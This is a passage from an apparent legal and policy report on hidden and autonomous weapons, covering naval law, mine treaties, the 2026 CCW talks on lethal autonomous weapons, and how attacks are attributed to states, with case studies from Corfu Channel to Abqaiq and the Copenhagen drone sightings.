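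The first reading seems stronger, mainly because the drones are not known to have killed or injured anyone. It would be much weaker if drones from the same lorries had killed soldiers at a barracks. Even then, lawyers would disagree about whether the disguise caused the deaths, since the drones would have flown some distance in plain view after leaving the lorries.

A lawful disguise can still endanger civilians. Russian guards now have a reason to treat any lorry near an air base as a possible weapon, and the drivers of the lorries Ukraine used reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine had a separate duty to take precautions for people near the launch sites, whichever reading of Article 37 is right.

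### Flags and foreign waters

A submarine must travel on the surface and show its flag in another state's territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. Article 20 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies this rule to submarines and "other underwater vehicles", so it covers crewless vehicles too. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

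The rule covers only a small part of the ocean. Submarines may stay submerged on the high seas and in the economic zones that extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Most naval powers think submarines may also stay submerged in straits used for international navigation, because they normally travel underwater.

A hidden vehicle could break the rule by accident. In the earlier example, a vehicle whose position estimate drifted by a nautical mile a day could be 30 nautical miles off after a month. Its planned route would have to stay at least 42 nautical miles from the coast to be sure of avoiding the territorial sea. A coastal state can order a warship that ignores its rules to leave its territorial sea immediately, but a silent vehicle with nobody aboard might not receive the order.

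Military aircraft must also carry markings that show their nationality and military character, a rule that states generally treat as customary law. The markings can be small and grey, and they do not make an aircraft visible on radar. They mainly let people identify an aircraft they have already found, so the rule addresses hidden ownership but does not restrict physical stealth.

### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

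States benefit if their crewless vessels count as warships, because other states may not board or seize a foreign warship in peacetime, and the traditional law of naval warfare allows only warships to carry out attacks. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

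Read literally, the last condition excludes a vessel with nobody aboard. Others argue that the crew can work elsewhere. Governments developed these conditions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to end privateering, in which private ships fought for a state, and to make a disciplined force accountable for every attack. A naval crew controlling a vessel from shore serves that purpose well enough.

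This reply is less convincing for a submarine that is out of contact. A crew ashore that cannot send orders for 12 hours has about as much command over the vessel as it would over a mine. The navy could argue that the officer who planned the patrol is in command and answers for it, but that argument depends on accepting control before launch as sufficient. Marking is also a problem, because a small vehicle may have no room for visible marks or no surface that anyone will see.

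In December 2016, China's navy took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippines. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and said it carried markings in English. China described it as an unidentified device and returned it after five days. In its legal handbook, the US Navy claims that such craft are immune because they are government vessels, even if they are not warships. That immunity would protect a survey glider, but it does not establish that an armed vehicle may attack.

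A navy could also argue that the vehicle is a weapon belonging to the ship that launched it, like a torpedo, and so needs no crew or flag. But a torpedo has no right to cross another state's territorial sea. A government that called the vehicle a vessel when another state seized it, but a munition when asked why it had no markings, would be claiming the legal benefits of both categories while avoiding their duties. States may care less about the category than lawyers do. Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with explosive crewless boats since 2022, and few governments seem to have objected that the boats were not warships.

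### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

Mines are the oldest hidden weapons that strike without anyone deciding to attack at that moment, and governments began regulating them after they killed large numbers of bystanders. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that later drifted across shipping routes. China was neutral, but its delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that leftover mines had killed five or six hundred of its people.

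The conference produced Hague Convention VIII, which is still in force. It has different rules for different weapons:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

A state that stops watching its mines must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The International Court of Justice relied on this duty when it ruled on mines laid outside Nicaragua's harbours.

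The convention limits how long a weapon can remain dangerous after its user loses control of it, and therefore how far it can travel in that state. A mine drifting at 2 knots covers 2 nautical miles in an hour. The submarine in the earlier example covers 72 nautical miles in its 12 hours without contact. If the one-hour rule applied to the submarine and loss of contact counted as loss of control, the submarine would have to disarm itself after 6 nautical miles.

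The convention does not apply directly, because it covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and CAPTOR responded to sound. The San Remo Manual extends the principle to modern mines by requiring them to neutralise themselves if they come loose or if control over them "is otherwise lost". A navy would reply, with some justification, that a submarine following its programme is under control even when silent, because a working submarine does not drift with the current as a loose mine does. But a submarine with a navigation fault is much more like the loose mine.

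### Landmines that people must be able to find

Several CCW rules deal directly with detectability. The convention's first protocol bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because surgeons could not find them in the body. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, bans anti-personnel landmines that ordinary mine detectors cannot find. Each mine must return a signal at least as strong as that from a single 8-gram piece of iron, about the size of a 1-centimetre cube. The protocol also bans mines that explode in response to a detector.

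Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery need a limited lifespan as well. Under the protocol, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. For 10,000 mines, the limits are

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines left after 30 days

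10,000 × 0.001 = 10 working mines after 120 days

If the full 1,000 are left after 30 days, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. Those 990 may still be in the ground with explosives inside, and someone has to clear them. This is one reason to require the signal even in a mine that switches itself off.

Amended Protocol II allows soldiers to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they fence and mark the minefield, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear it before they leave. The protocol therefore accepts human supervision in place of limits built into the mine. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left that treaty in late 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia, but they remain bound by Amended Protocol II.

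### What carries over to machines that move

Amended Protocol II covers munitions placed on, under or near the ground or another surface, and expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. A small drone that landed beside a road and exploded by itself when a lorry passed might count as a mine, but not if a person watching through its camera detonated it. An armed submarine falls outside the protocol whether or not a person gives the order to fire, so mine law can guide a future rule for it but does not provide one.

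The idea that an unwatched weapon must limit itself also applies well to autonomous vehicles. A navy could fit its vehicles with timers and backups that meet the same one-in-1,000 standard. In the earlier example of 500 lost vehicles, that standard would leave fewer than one armed on average, while a mechanism that worked 99% of the time would leave five. Permission to attack that expires, discussed above, limits the weapon in the same way before the vehicle is lost.

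Maps and warnings work poorly for weapons that move. An army can record where it laid a minefield and hand over the map after the war, but a navy can record at most the area where a moving vehicle is planned to operate. That area may cover thousands of square miles, and the record may be wrong if the vehicle has drifted.

A detectability rule is harder to transfer from mines to underwater vehicles. States accepted one for anti-personnel mines although it helps enemy engineers as well as civilians. The mines kept most of their military value, because a metal detector works only at very short range and sweeping a minefield still takes a long time. An underwater vehicle that enemy sonar could always find would lose most of its value. A more realistic rule might require a sound beacon, like those on aircraft flight recorders, that switches on when the vehicle's mission expires. The beacon would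 help people recover a lost vehicle without exposing one on patrol, although a navy might not want an enemy to recover its lost vehicles.

Even a limited rule could be hard to agree on. CCW states spent years discussing whether anti-vehicle mines should be detectable too, and failed to reach consensus in 2006. This suggests that governments resist such rules more strongly when the weapon is meant for military vehicles than when it mostly hurts people on foot.

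### Secret weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether any new weapon they develop or buy would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A hidden submarine would not fail a legal review because of stealth alone. Reviewers would need to know whether its torpedoes are lawful, how often its software confuses merchant ships with warships, how long it might be out of contact, and what waters it would enter. They might approve it for a stretch of open ocean and reject it for a ferry route.

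States have no duty to publish their reviews, and most do not. This matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles or shells, because outsiders can often test a rifle and see what it does. If a review approved the submarine only for empty waters, a legislator who did not know about that condition could not ask whether the navy was following it, and a foreign buyer might not know about it either. Secrecy protects real interests, since an enemy could exploit a list of the sounds that fool the software. But a state could publish its review procedure and the general conditions of an approval without revealing those details.

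Software updates can make a weapon's legal review out of date. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the CCW experts were working from in December 2025, would have had states review any change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. After the experts adopted their final report in September 2026, France's delegate listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from it, according to a United Nations transcript. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct reviews only as its own legal obligations required.

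### What the CCW experts agreed

The experts had spent three years writing "elements of an instrument", provisions that a future treaty or set of guidelines could contain. They adopted them by consensus in a session dated 4 September 2026, which ended in the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Besides characterising autonomous weapons, the experts' report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

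For a hidden weapon, it matters a lot when people have to exercise that control. Italy's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the agreed text lets them do so "directly or indirectly". Before the text was adopted, Türkiye said for the record that it should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. A navy could use both statements to argue that orders given before launch are enough.

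The December draft was more specific about limits that work without contact with the weapon. It called on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out autonomously. It also called on them to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a submarine that nobody could reach would comply if it had a reliable timer, much as a scattered landmine does under Amended Protocol II. Some of these measures may not be in the final report, which Panama's delegate regretted left out guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

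The December draft contains no rule on detectability. It does not require a weapon to carry marks, give off a minimum signal or reveal itself after its mission ends. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor the published accounts of the last-minute changes mention such a rule, so the experts probably did not add one, though this is not confirmed.

The closest provision, on traceability, appeared in the July 2026 draft together with predictability, reliability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It concerned how a weapon operates, so that investigators could reconstruct how it came to attack a target. If a submarine had sunk a ferry, traceability could have helped show whether the software, the target list or the commander's instructions were at fault, but it would not have helped a coastguard find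 the submarine or learn who owned it.

### What the experts removed

The final report omits traceability and the three related requirements. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The report also no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and its scope was narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

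IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a more detailed *Washington Post* account of the final day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed, among other provisions, a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of the same account, they proposed edits faster than smaller delegations could respond.

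The deleted target review could have greatly restricted a silent submarine, depending on how the clause was worded. If a person had to check each ship that the software identified, the submarine would have had to contact that person before every attack. The clause would have changed little if approving a class of ships before launch counted as a review. IANS does not give the exact wording, so it is unclear which version the experts gave up.

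The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had made some of the cuts earlier. On 3 September he explained that he had removed a paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had (transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria regretted the removal and said that the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The paragraph was probably a version of a clause in the December draft against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law.

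In den Bosch had kept the disputed technical terms that day and added an explanation of them. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law. That is the best argument for removing them, because a vague new term might later be read as a new legal duty. Without them, though, the text no longer says states should build weapons whose behaviour they can predict and explain. A commander needs to know how a weapon will behave, and why, if it will soon be out of contact.

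Narrowing the scope to humanitarian law especially affects hidden weapons, because a state could use one secretly where there is no armed conflict. If a small drone killed a political exile in a peaceful country, human rights law and the UN Charter would matter most. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a non-binding resolution, affirmed that both apply to autonomous weapons, along with international criminal law. These bodies of law still apply after the September report, but states would have to look outside it to see what they require.

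### What governments and campaigners want

The United States praised the report and asked for more time. Its delegate wanted a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states describe how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin reported that a senior diplomat told Reuters the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The diplomat said Washington preferred something like guidelines to a treaty because it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Its votes at the General Assembly fit that account, since it supported the 2024 resolution and opposed the one in 2025.

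Russia also welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. Its delegate argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that the talks should stay in the CCW. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. India wanted the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how states were applying the agreed elements at home.

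The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than existing law. It proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out targets such as a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may no longer be one by the time a weapon strikes.

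Under this second ICRC restriction, an armed submarine could hunt warships on its own, but not merchant ships that an enemy had temporarily used to carry troops or weapons. The navy would lose some lawful targets, but the submarine would be less likely to sink a ship whose status had changed while the submarine was silent. The software could still mistake a freighter for a warship, so the submarine would also need the limits on area and time.

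Support for binding rules grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By September there were 76, including 70 (about 55%) of the CCW's 128 parties. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was open to combining it with political commitments. Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate, and France said it could support one but would accept an alternative if that was needed for consensus.

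Votes at the UN General Assembly show wider but vaguer support. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called that resolution modest because it did not ask for negotiations to start. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution that called for states to negotiate an instrument, with 163 in favour, according to the ICRC statement reported by Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. These votes are not binding, and a state can vote for an "instrument" without agreeing that it should be a treaty.

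### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. Campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within a year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reported that the experts must also advise in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol is one of the options.

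The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", its president, Julien Thoni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits, according to *Guardian* reporting summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The same summary lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, although such weapons could be useful to it in the war it is fighting.

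Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. CCW states have for the first time told the experts to produce an instrument on these weapons, but the CCW works by consensus, so states that oppose a treaty can still block one in 2028.

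At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. Some of those states could take the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. A treaty made there would not need American or Russian consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

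## How can a hidden attack be traced to a state?

The law on autonomous weapons protects a victim only if somebody can show which state broke it. After a hidden attack, investigators have to identify the machine that did the damage and then work out who sent it. Lawyers also have to decide whether the attack legally counts as an act of a state.

Suppose a torpedo sinks a ferry and divers recover the torpedo's motor. The markings may show that a factory in one country built the torpedo, but that country may have sold it to a second, whose navy may have passed it to an armed group. Even if the group admitted firing the torpedo, it would be unclear whether either government was legally responsible.

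*Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) draws on work by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan to describe a similar separation for cyberattacks. Investigators ask how an attack worked, what it involved, and who ordered it and why, with each answer less certain than the last. Jain adds that attribution is partly a political judgement. A minister who needs an answer overnight may accept evidence that a court would reject.

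### When an act counts as a state's

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules about whose acts count as the state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

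Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state. Armed forces are organs, so an attack by a state's navy is an act of that state. Article 7 extends this to acts in which an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If a naval officer launched a crewless submarine into waters that headquarters had forbidden, the state would still be responsible for the launch.

Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. That link is much harder to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua merely because it had financed, trained and armed them. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took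 place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaragua's harbours, because people in the pay of an American agency had laid them under American supervision.

On that standard, a government that gives a militia a stealthy drone is not automatically responsible for the militia's attacks with it. The government probably would be responsible if its own officers chose the target and directed the launch. Supplying the drone might still break a different rule, such as an arms embargo.

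A state can also be responsible for failing to deal with someone else's act. If a crowd seizes an embassy, the host government is responsible for failing to protect the building, though not for the crowd's conduct. This matters after a hidden attack, when a victim may be able to prove that a government knew about a weapon but not who put it there.

### Does autonomy break the link?

If a navy launches an autonomous submarine, whatever the submarine attacks is the state's act, including ships that nobody meant to hit, because the people who deployed it were performing a function of the state. A government might argue that sinking the ferry was the software's act, not the state's, because nobody in its navy chose to attack it. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects this argument because she sees attribution as a legal rule, not a finding about physical causes.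 Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's articles, made the same point when he wrote that a state has no activities of its own in the physical sense.

Gaeta was responding to another legal scholar, Bérénice Boutin, who thinks a human act must cause the breach. Boutin finds such an act when an operator controls the weapon. When an operator can only override it, she looks instead to the officials who authorised it and set its limits. But if nobody can intervene after launch, as with a submarine that is out of contact, she considers the link to any human act too weak. She would then treat the weapon as if it were acting under the state's direction and control, as in Article 8.

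Gaeta replies that this is inconsistent. If the decision to use a weapon is enough to make the state responsible when an operator has a limited chance to override it, it should also be enough when the operator has no chance. The Commission also deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution. Relying on Article 8 could even let a state escape responsibility for attacks it did not intend. Boutin wants Article 7 to cover attacks that go beyond the weapon's instructions, but Gaeta points out that Article 7 does not apply to conduct attributed under Article 8.

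Gaeta's argument seems right for weapons in military hands. Additional Protocol I supports it by making each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Her approach also prevents states from gaining an advantage by using software that nobody can explain. But it applies only once someone has established whose forces launched the weapon.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that existing law makes states responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because a commander always decides to use them. She proposes that states treat future weapons as agents, much like state organs, if those weapons could change their own rules of operation beyond set limits. The weapons' conduct would then count directly as the state's. The International Court of Justice has defined an agent as any person through whom an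 organisation acts, and Pacholska sees no reason to exclude objects. She acknowledges that her proposal is not existing law, and she does not want to make the machine a legal person.

Her main reason is fairness to commanders. Suppose a weapon passes its legal review and then malfunctions in conditions just like those in its tests. If the state is responsible only because the commander was wrong to launch it, the commander may face charges for an accident nobody could have expected. This is less of a problem under Gaeta's account, because the strike itself is the state's act whether or not the commander was at fault.

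States could instead agree to pay for any harm their weapons cause. Pacholska notes that a special liability regime already exists for space objects. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. But nobody doubted whose satellite it was, whereas a state that wanted to deny an attack could say the weapon belonged to someone else.

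### Was the attack unlawful?

An attack can be a state's act without being illegal. Pacholska imagines villagers fleeing an armed group at night towards a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's defence system flags them as a possible threat. In one version, sentries look at the villagers and agree, and the commander gives the order to fire. In another, the system fires on its own.

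Pacholska argues that the first attack may be lawful if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. The second is unlawful because the base did not do everything feasible to check who the people were. In Gaeta's stricter view, an attack on civilians breaks the law even if the attacker made a reasonable mistake. Few courts have ruled on this question. Pacholska's best precedent is a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but did not find that Eritrea had meant to target civilians.

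This disagreement would matter if a silent submarine sank a ferry. Gaeta would hold the state responsible once investigators had shown whose submarine it was, while Pacholska would also have them ask what checks were feasible. The navy could argue that its operators could not check the target without exposing the submarine, and the victim could reply that the navy should not have sent it into waters with ferries. A state might also blame a malfunction beyond its control, but Gaeta thinks a weapon failure would rarely meet the strict conditions for that defence.

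### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Forty-five officers and sailors died, according to the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary of its 1949 judgment. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945, so somebody had laid the mines recently. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel again and cut loose 22 German-made mines.

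The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania was unlikely to have laid them itself because it had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help or consent. The Court held that Britain had not proved this, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

Britain won with a narrower claim that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court did not presume that Albania knew just because the mines were in its waters, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. But Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It gave special weight to facts that supported each other and led logically to one conclusion.

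Some of those facts concerned Albania's behaviour. It guarded its waters closely, and in May 1946 one of its coastal batteries fired towards two British cruisers. When it learned about the minefield, it protested against the British navy's activities but not against the minelaying. It did not warn ships or open a judicial investigation.

Other evidence came from the coast. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have worked there for at least two hours. Naval experts appointed by the Court visited the site and concluded that lookouts with binoculars would have seen the minelayers in normal weather. The Court decided by 11 votes to 5 that Albania was responsible, because it had known about the minefield and had failed to warn the ships. The Court later set the compensation at £843,947.

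The Court also ruled unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission. Britain said it had needed to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The judges rejected that excuse but still used what the sweep had found as evidence. A state that suspects a hidden weapon in foreign waters may therefore have to choose between obeying the law and getting the evidence.

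The Corfu reasoning would be less useful against a crewless submarine. A lookout certain to see a ship 500 metres away could easily miss a quiet vehicle laying mines underwater. The coastal government could then plausibly claim that it had learned about the minefield from the explosion. No state has exclusive control of the high seas, so a victim there would have a weaker case for relying so heavily on circumstantial evidence.

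### The mine that hit an American warship

During the Iran-Iraq War, the United States twice attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf and said it was acting in self-defence. The first attack, in October 1987, came three days after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The second came in April 1988, four days after a mine damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on the Oil Platforms case in 2003.

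The evidence that Iran had laid the mine was fairly good. American, Belgian and Dutch forces had found other mines nearby, with serial numbers that matched those of mines aboard an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*. The United States had boarded that vessel in 1987 and said it had caught the crew laying mines. But both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so an Iranian minefield in the area did not prove that Iran had laid the mine that exploded. The International Court of Justice described the serial numbers as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

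The evidence about the missile was weaker. The United States had recovered no fragments of it and relied on an expert's statement about fragments from earlier attacks. The judges found the satellite images of the alleged launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. He had signed English and Arabic versions of the statement, and the Arabic one did not give the missile's direction.

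The United States also cited shipping organisations and a defence magazine that had blamed Iran. The Court replied that many reports may come from one source, in which case they are worth no more than that source. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that Iran was responsible, and then reads three reports blaming Iran. Each report is four times as likely to appear if Iran did it as if it did not. If the reports are independent, the odds become

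4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

which is a probability of about 98%. If all three repeat the same official briefing, they count only once, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%.

### Why Britain succeeded and the United States did not

The evidence that Iran laid the mine was arguably stronger than any evidence about who laid the mines near Corfu. But Britain wanted compensation for Albania's failure to warn ships, so it could win without identifying the minelayer. The United States was trying to justify its own attacks, so it had to show that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it.

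Although Iran had brought the case, the United States bore the burden of proof because it claimed self-defence. The Court said it did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile. If the evidence was insufficient to show that Iran had fired it, the American argument failed.

Location also affected how easily an attack could be traced. One government closely watched the waters where the British ships were hit, so it was hard to believe that it knew nothing. In the Gulf, two enemies were laying mines, so there was another plausible suspect whichever one was accused.

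The American self-defence argument might still have failed with better evidence about the mine. The Court accepted that the mining of a single warship might justify self-defence, but it was not satisfied that attacking the platforms was a necessary response. It also considered the April 1988 operation disproportionate, because American forces had destroyed two Iranian frigates and other targets in response to a mine that killed nobody. Iran won no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not breached the commerce treaty under which Iran had sued. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the Court took the wrong approach to the dispute and dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence.

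The Court has no single standard of proof. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, finds that it asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations but may accept "sufficient" evidence in other types of case. A government with incomplete evidence about a hidden weapon may therefore do better to accuse another state of failing to prevent or warn of an attack than of carrying one out.

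Court rulings also come too late to guide a military response. The judgment on the platforms came more than 15 years after the mine exploded. The Hoover Institution essay suggests that attribution may have to take hours, not days or months, to help a government under attack.

### What physical evidence can show

Debris is often the best evidence of which machine carried out an attack. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. A trawler brought up a torpedo's propellers and motor from the seabed, and investigators from South Korea and several other countries matched them to drawings of a torpedo that North Korea offered for export. North Korea denied responsibility, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming a culprit. The investigators knew where the ship had sunk, and the water was less than 50 metres deep. Recovering the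 same parts from several kilometres down would have been much harder.

Investigators can sometimes trace a machine to its manufacturer through its components. Serial numbers and production dates may reveal which factory made a part and who bought it. Ordinary electronics are less helpful because drone builders in many countries use the same chips. An unusual engine or gyroscope is better evidence, especially if investigators have seen the same design in a weapon whose owner they know. A state that wants to avoid blame can use a widely sold weapon or one that its enemy also owns.

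A flight path can point back to a launch site, but if a witness misjudges a missile's direction by 10 degrees, the estimated launch point 100 km away moves by about 17 km. In the dispute over the *Sea Isle City*, Iran suggested that Iraq might have fired from positions just west of Iranian-held territory, so an error of that size could have pointed to the wrong country. Iran also argued that the missile could have flown a curved or bent route. American experts disagreed, and the Court did not settle the point. A drone programmed to make several turns can easily approach from a misleading direction, although its fuel still limits how far it can travel.

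Intercepted signals can reveal an operator's location or a commander's discussion of an attack. If a weapon needs no contact after launch, there may be nothing to intercept during the attack, and investigators would have to rely on messages sent before or after it. Governments often keep such intercepts secret to protect their methods, so other states must decide whether to trust an accusation they can't check. A computer recovered from the weapon might contain its route and instructions, unless the weapon erased them or the explosion destroyed them.

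### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. The attack temporarily cut Saudi oil production by about half. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and receives support from Iran, said they had carried it out with ten drones.

The wreckage did not fit that account. Saudi officials displayed weapon parts and said the attackers had used 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. The damage indicated that the weapons had come from the north, while Yemen is to the south. According to an interim American assessment that Reuters reported in December 2019, the drones could fly at most about 900 km, and one had passed over a point about 200 km northwest of its target. The nearest Houthi territory was more than 1,000 km from Abqaiq, even in a straight line.

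The United States blamed Iran within a day of the attack, and Britain, France and Germany did so nine days after it. Iran denied it. In December 2019 the UN Secretary-General reported that his staff could not yet confirm independently that the weapons were Iranian. In January 2020 a UN panel of experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, citing the weapons' range and direction. By June 2020 the Secretary-General's staff had concluded that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin.

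None of the UN findings identified the launch site or the people who fired the weapons. If Iran's armed forces launched them, the attack was Iran's act under Article 4. If a militia in another country launched them, Article 8 would require proof that Iran had instructed, directed or controlled the attack. Proof that Iran had built the missiles would not be enough. The public evidence makes Iranian involvement very likely, but most of it concerns the weapons rather than who ordered the attack.

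The case also shows why investigators can't simply accept a claim of responsibility. A group may claim somebody else's attack to look powerful or to protect an ally. The Abqaiq claim failed because the weapons left a lot of wreckage on land that the victim controlled.

### The sightings over Denmark

Investigators must first establish that there was a machine to trace. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for several hours after people reported drones. Police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to the Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Officials had decided not to shoot because of the risk to passengers and aircraft. TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025) reports that police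 suggested the pilot wanted to show certain abilities.

Aalborg's airport, in northern Denmark, later closed after drone sightings (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Denmark*). Observers then reported drones at military sites, and the government banned civilian drone flights for five days while it prepared to host European leaders (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far and said she could not rule out Russian involvement, but Russia denied any role.

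Danish police investigated the objects over Copenhagen for nine months and found no evidence that they were drones, Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported on 25 June in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen said that police could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity in and around the airport. They had identified no suspects and closed the case, according to the same wire story in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News.

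sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), an article in the drone industry's trade press, describes an airport worker whose report helped close the airspace. She described a square object about 1.5 metres wide with a propeller at each corner, and a smaller, faster white one. Both had bright lights. She also told investigators that she had never seen a real drone, only drones in films and on the news. Her honesty about this makes her a credible witness to having seen something, but a much less reliable one about what it was.

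The police result removes the basis for treating the Copenhagen incident as a known attack, let alone a known Russian one. It does not prove that the sky was empty or settle what people saw at the other sites. Suspicions about hidden machines are particularly hard to disprove, because a well-hidden drone might leave no trace. The bright lights are a reason for doubt here, since somebody hiding a drone would normally switch them off.

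### The drone in Libya

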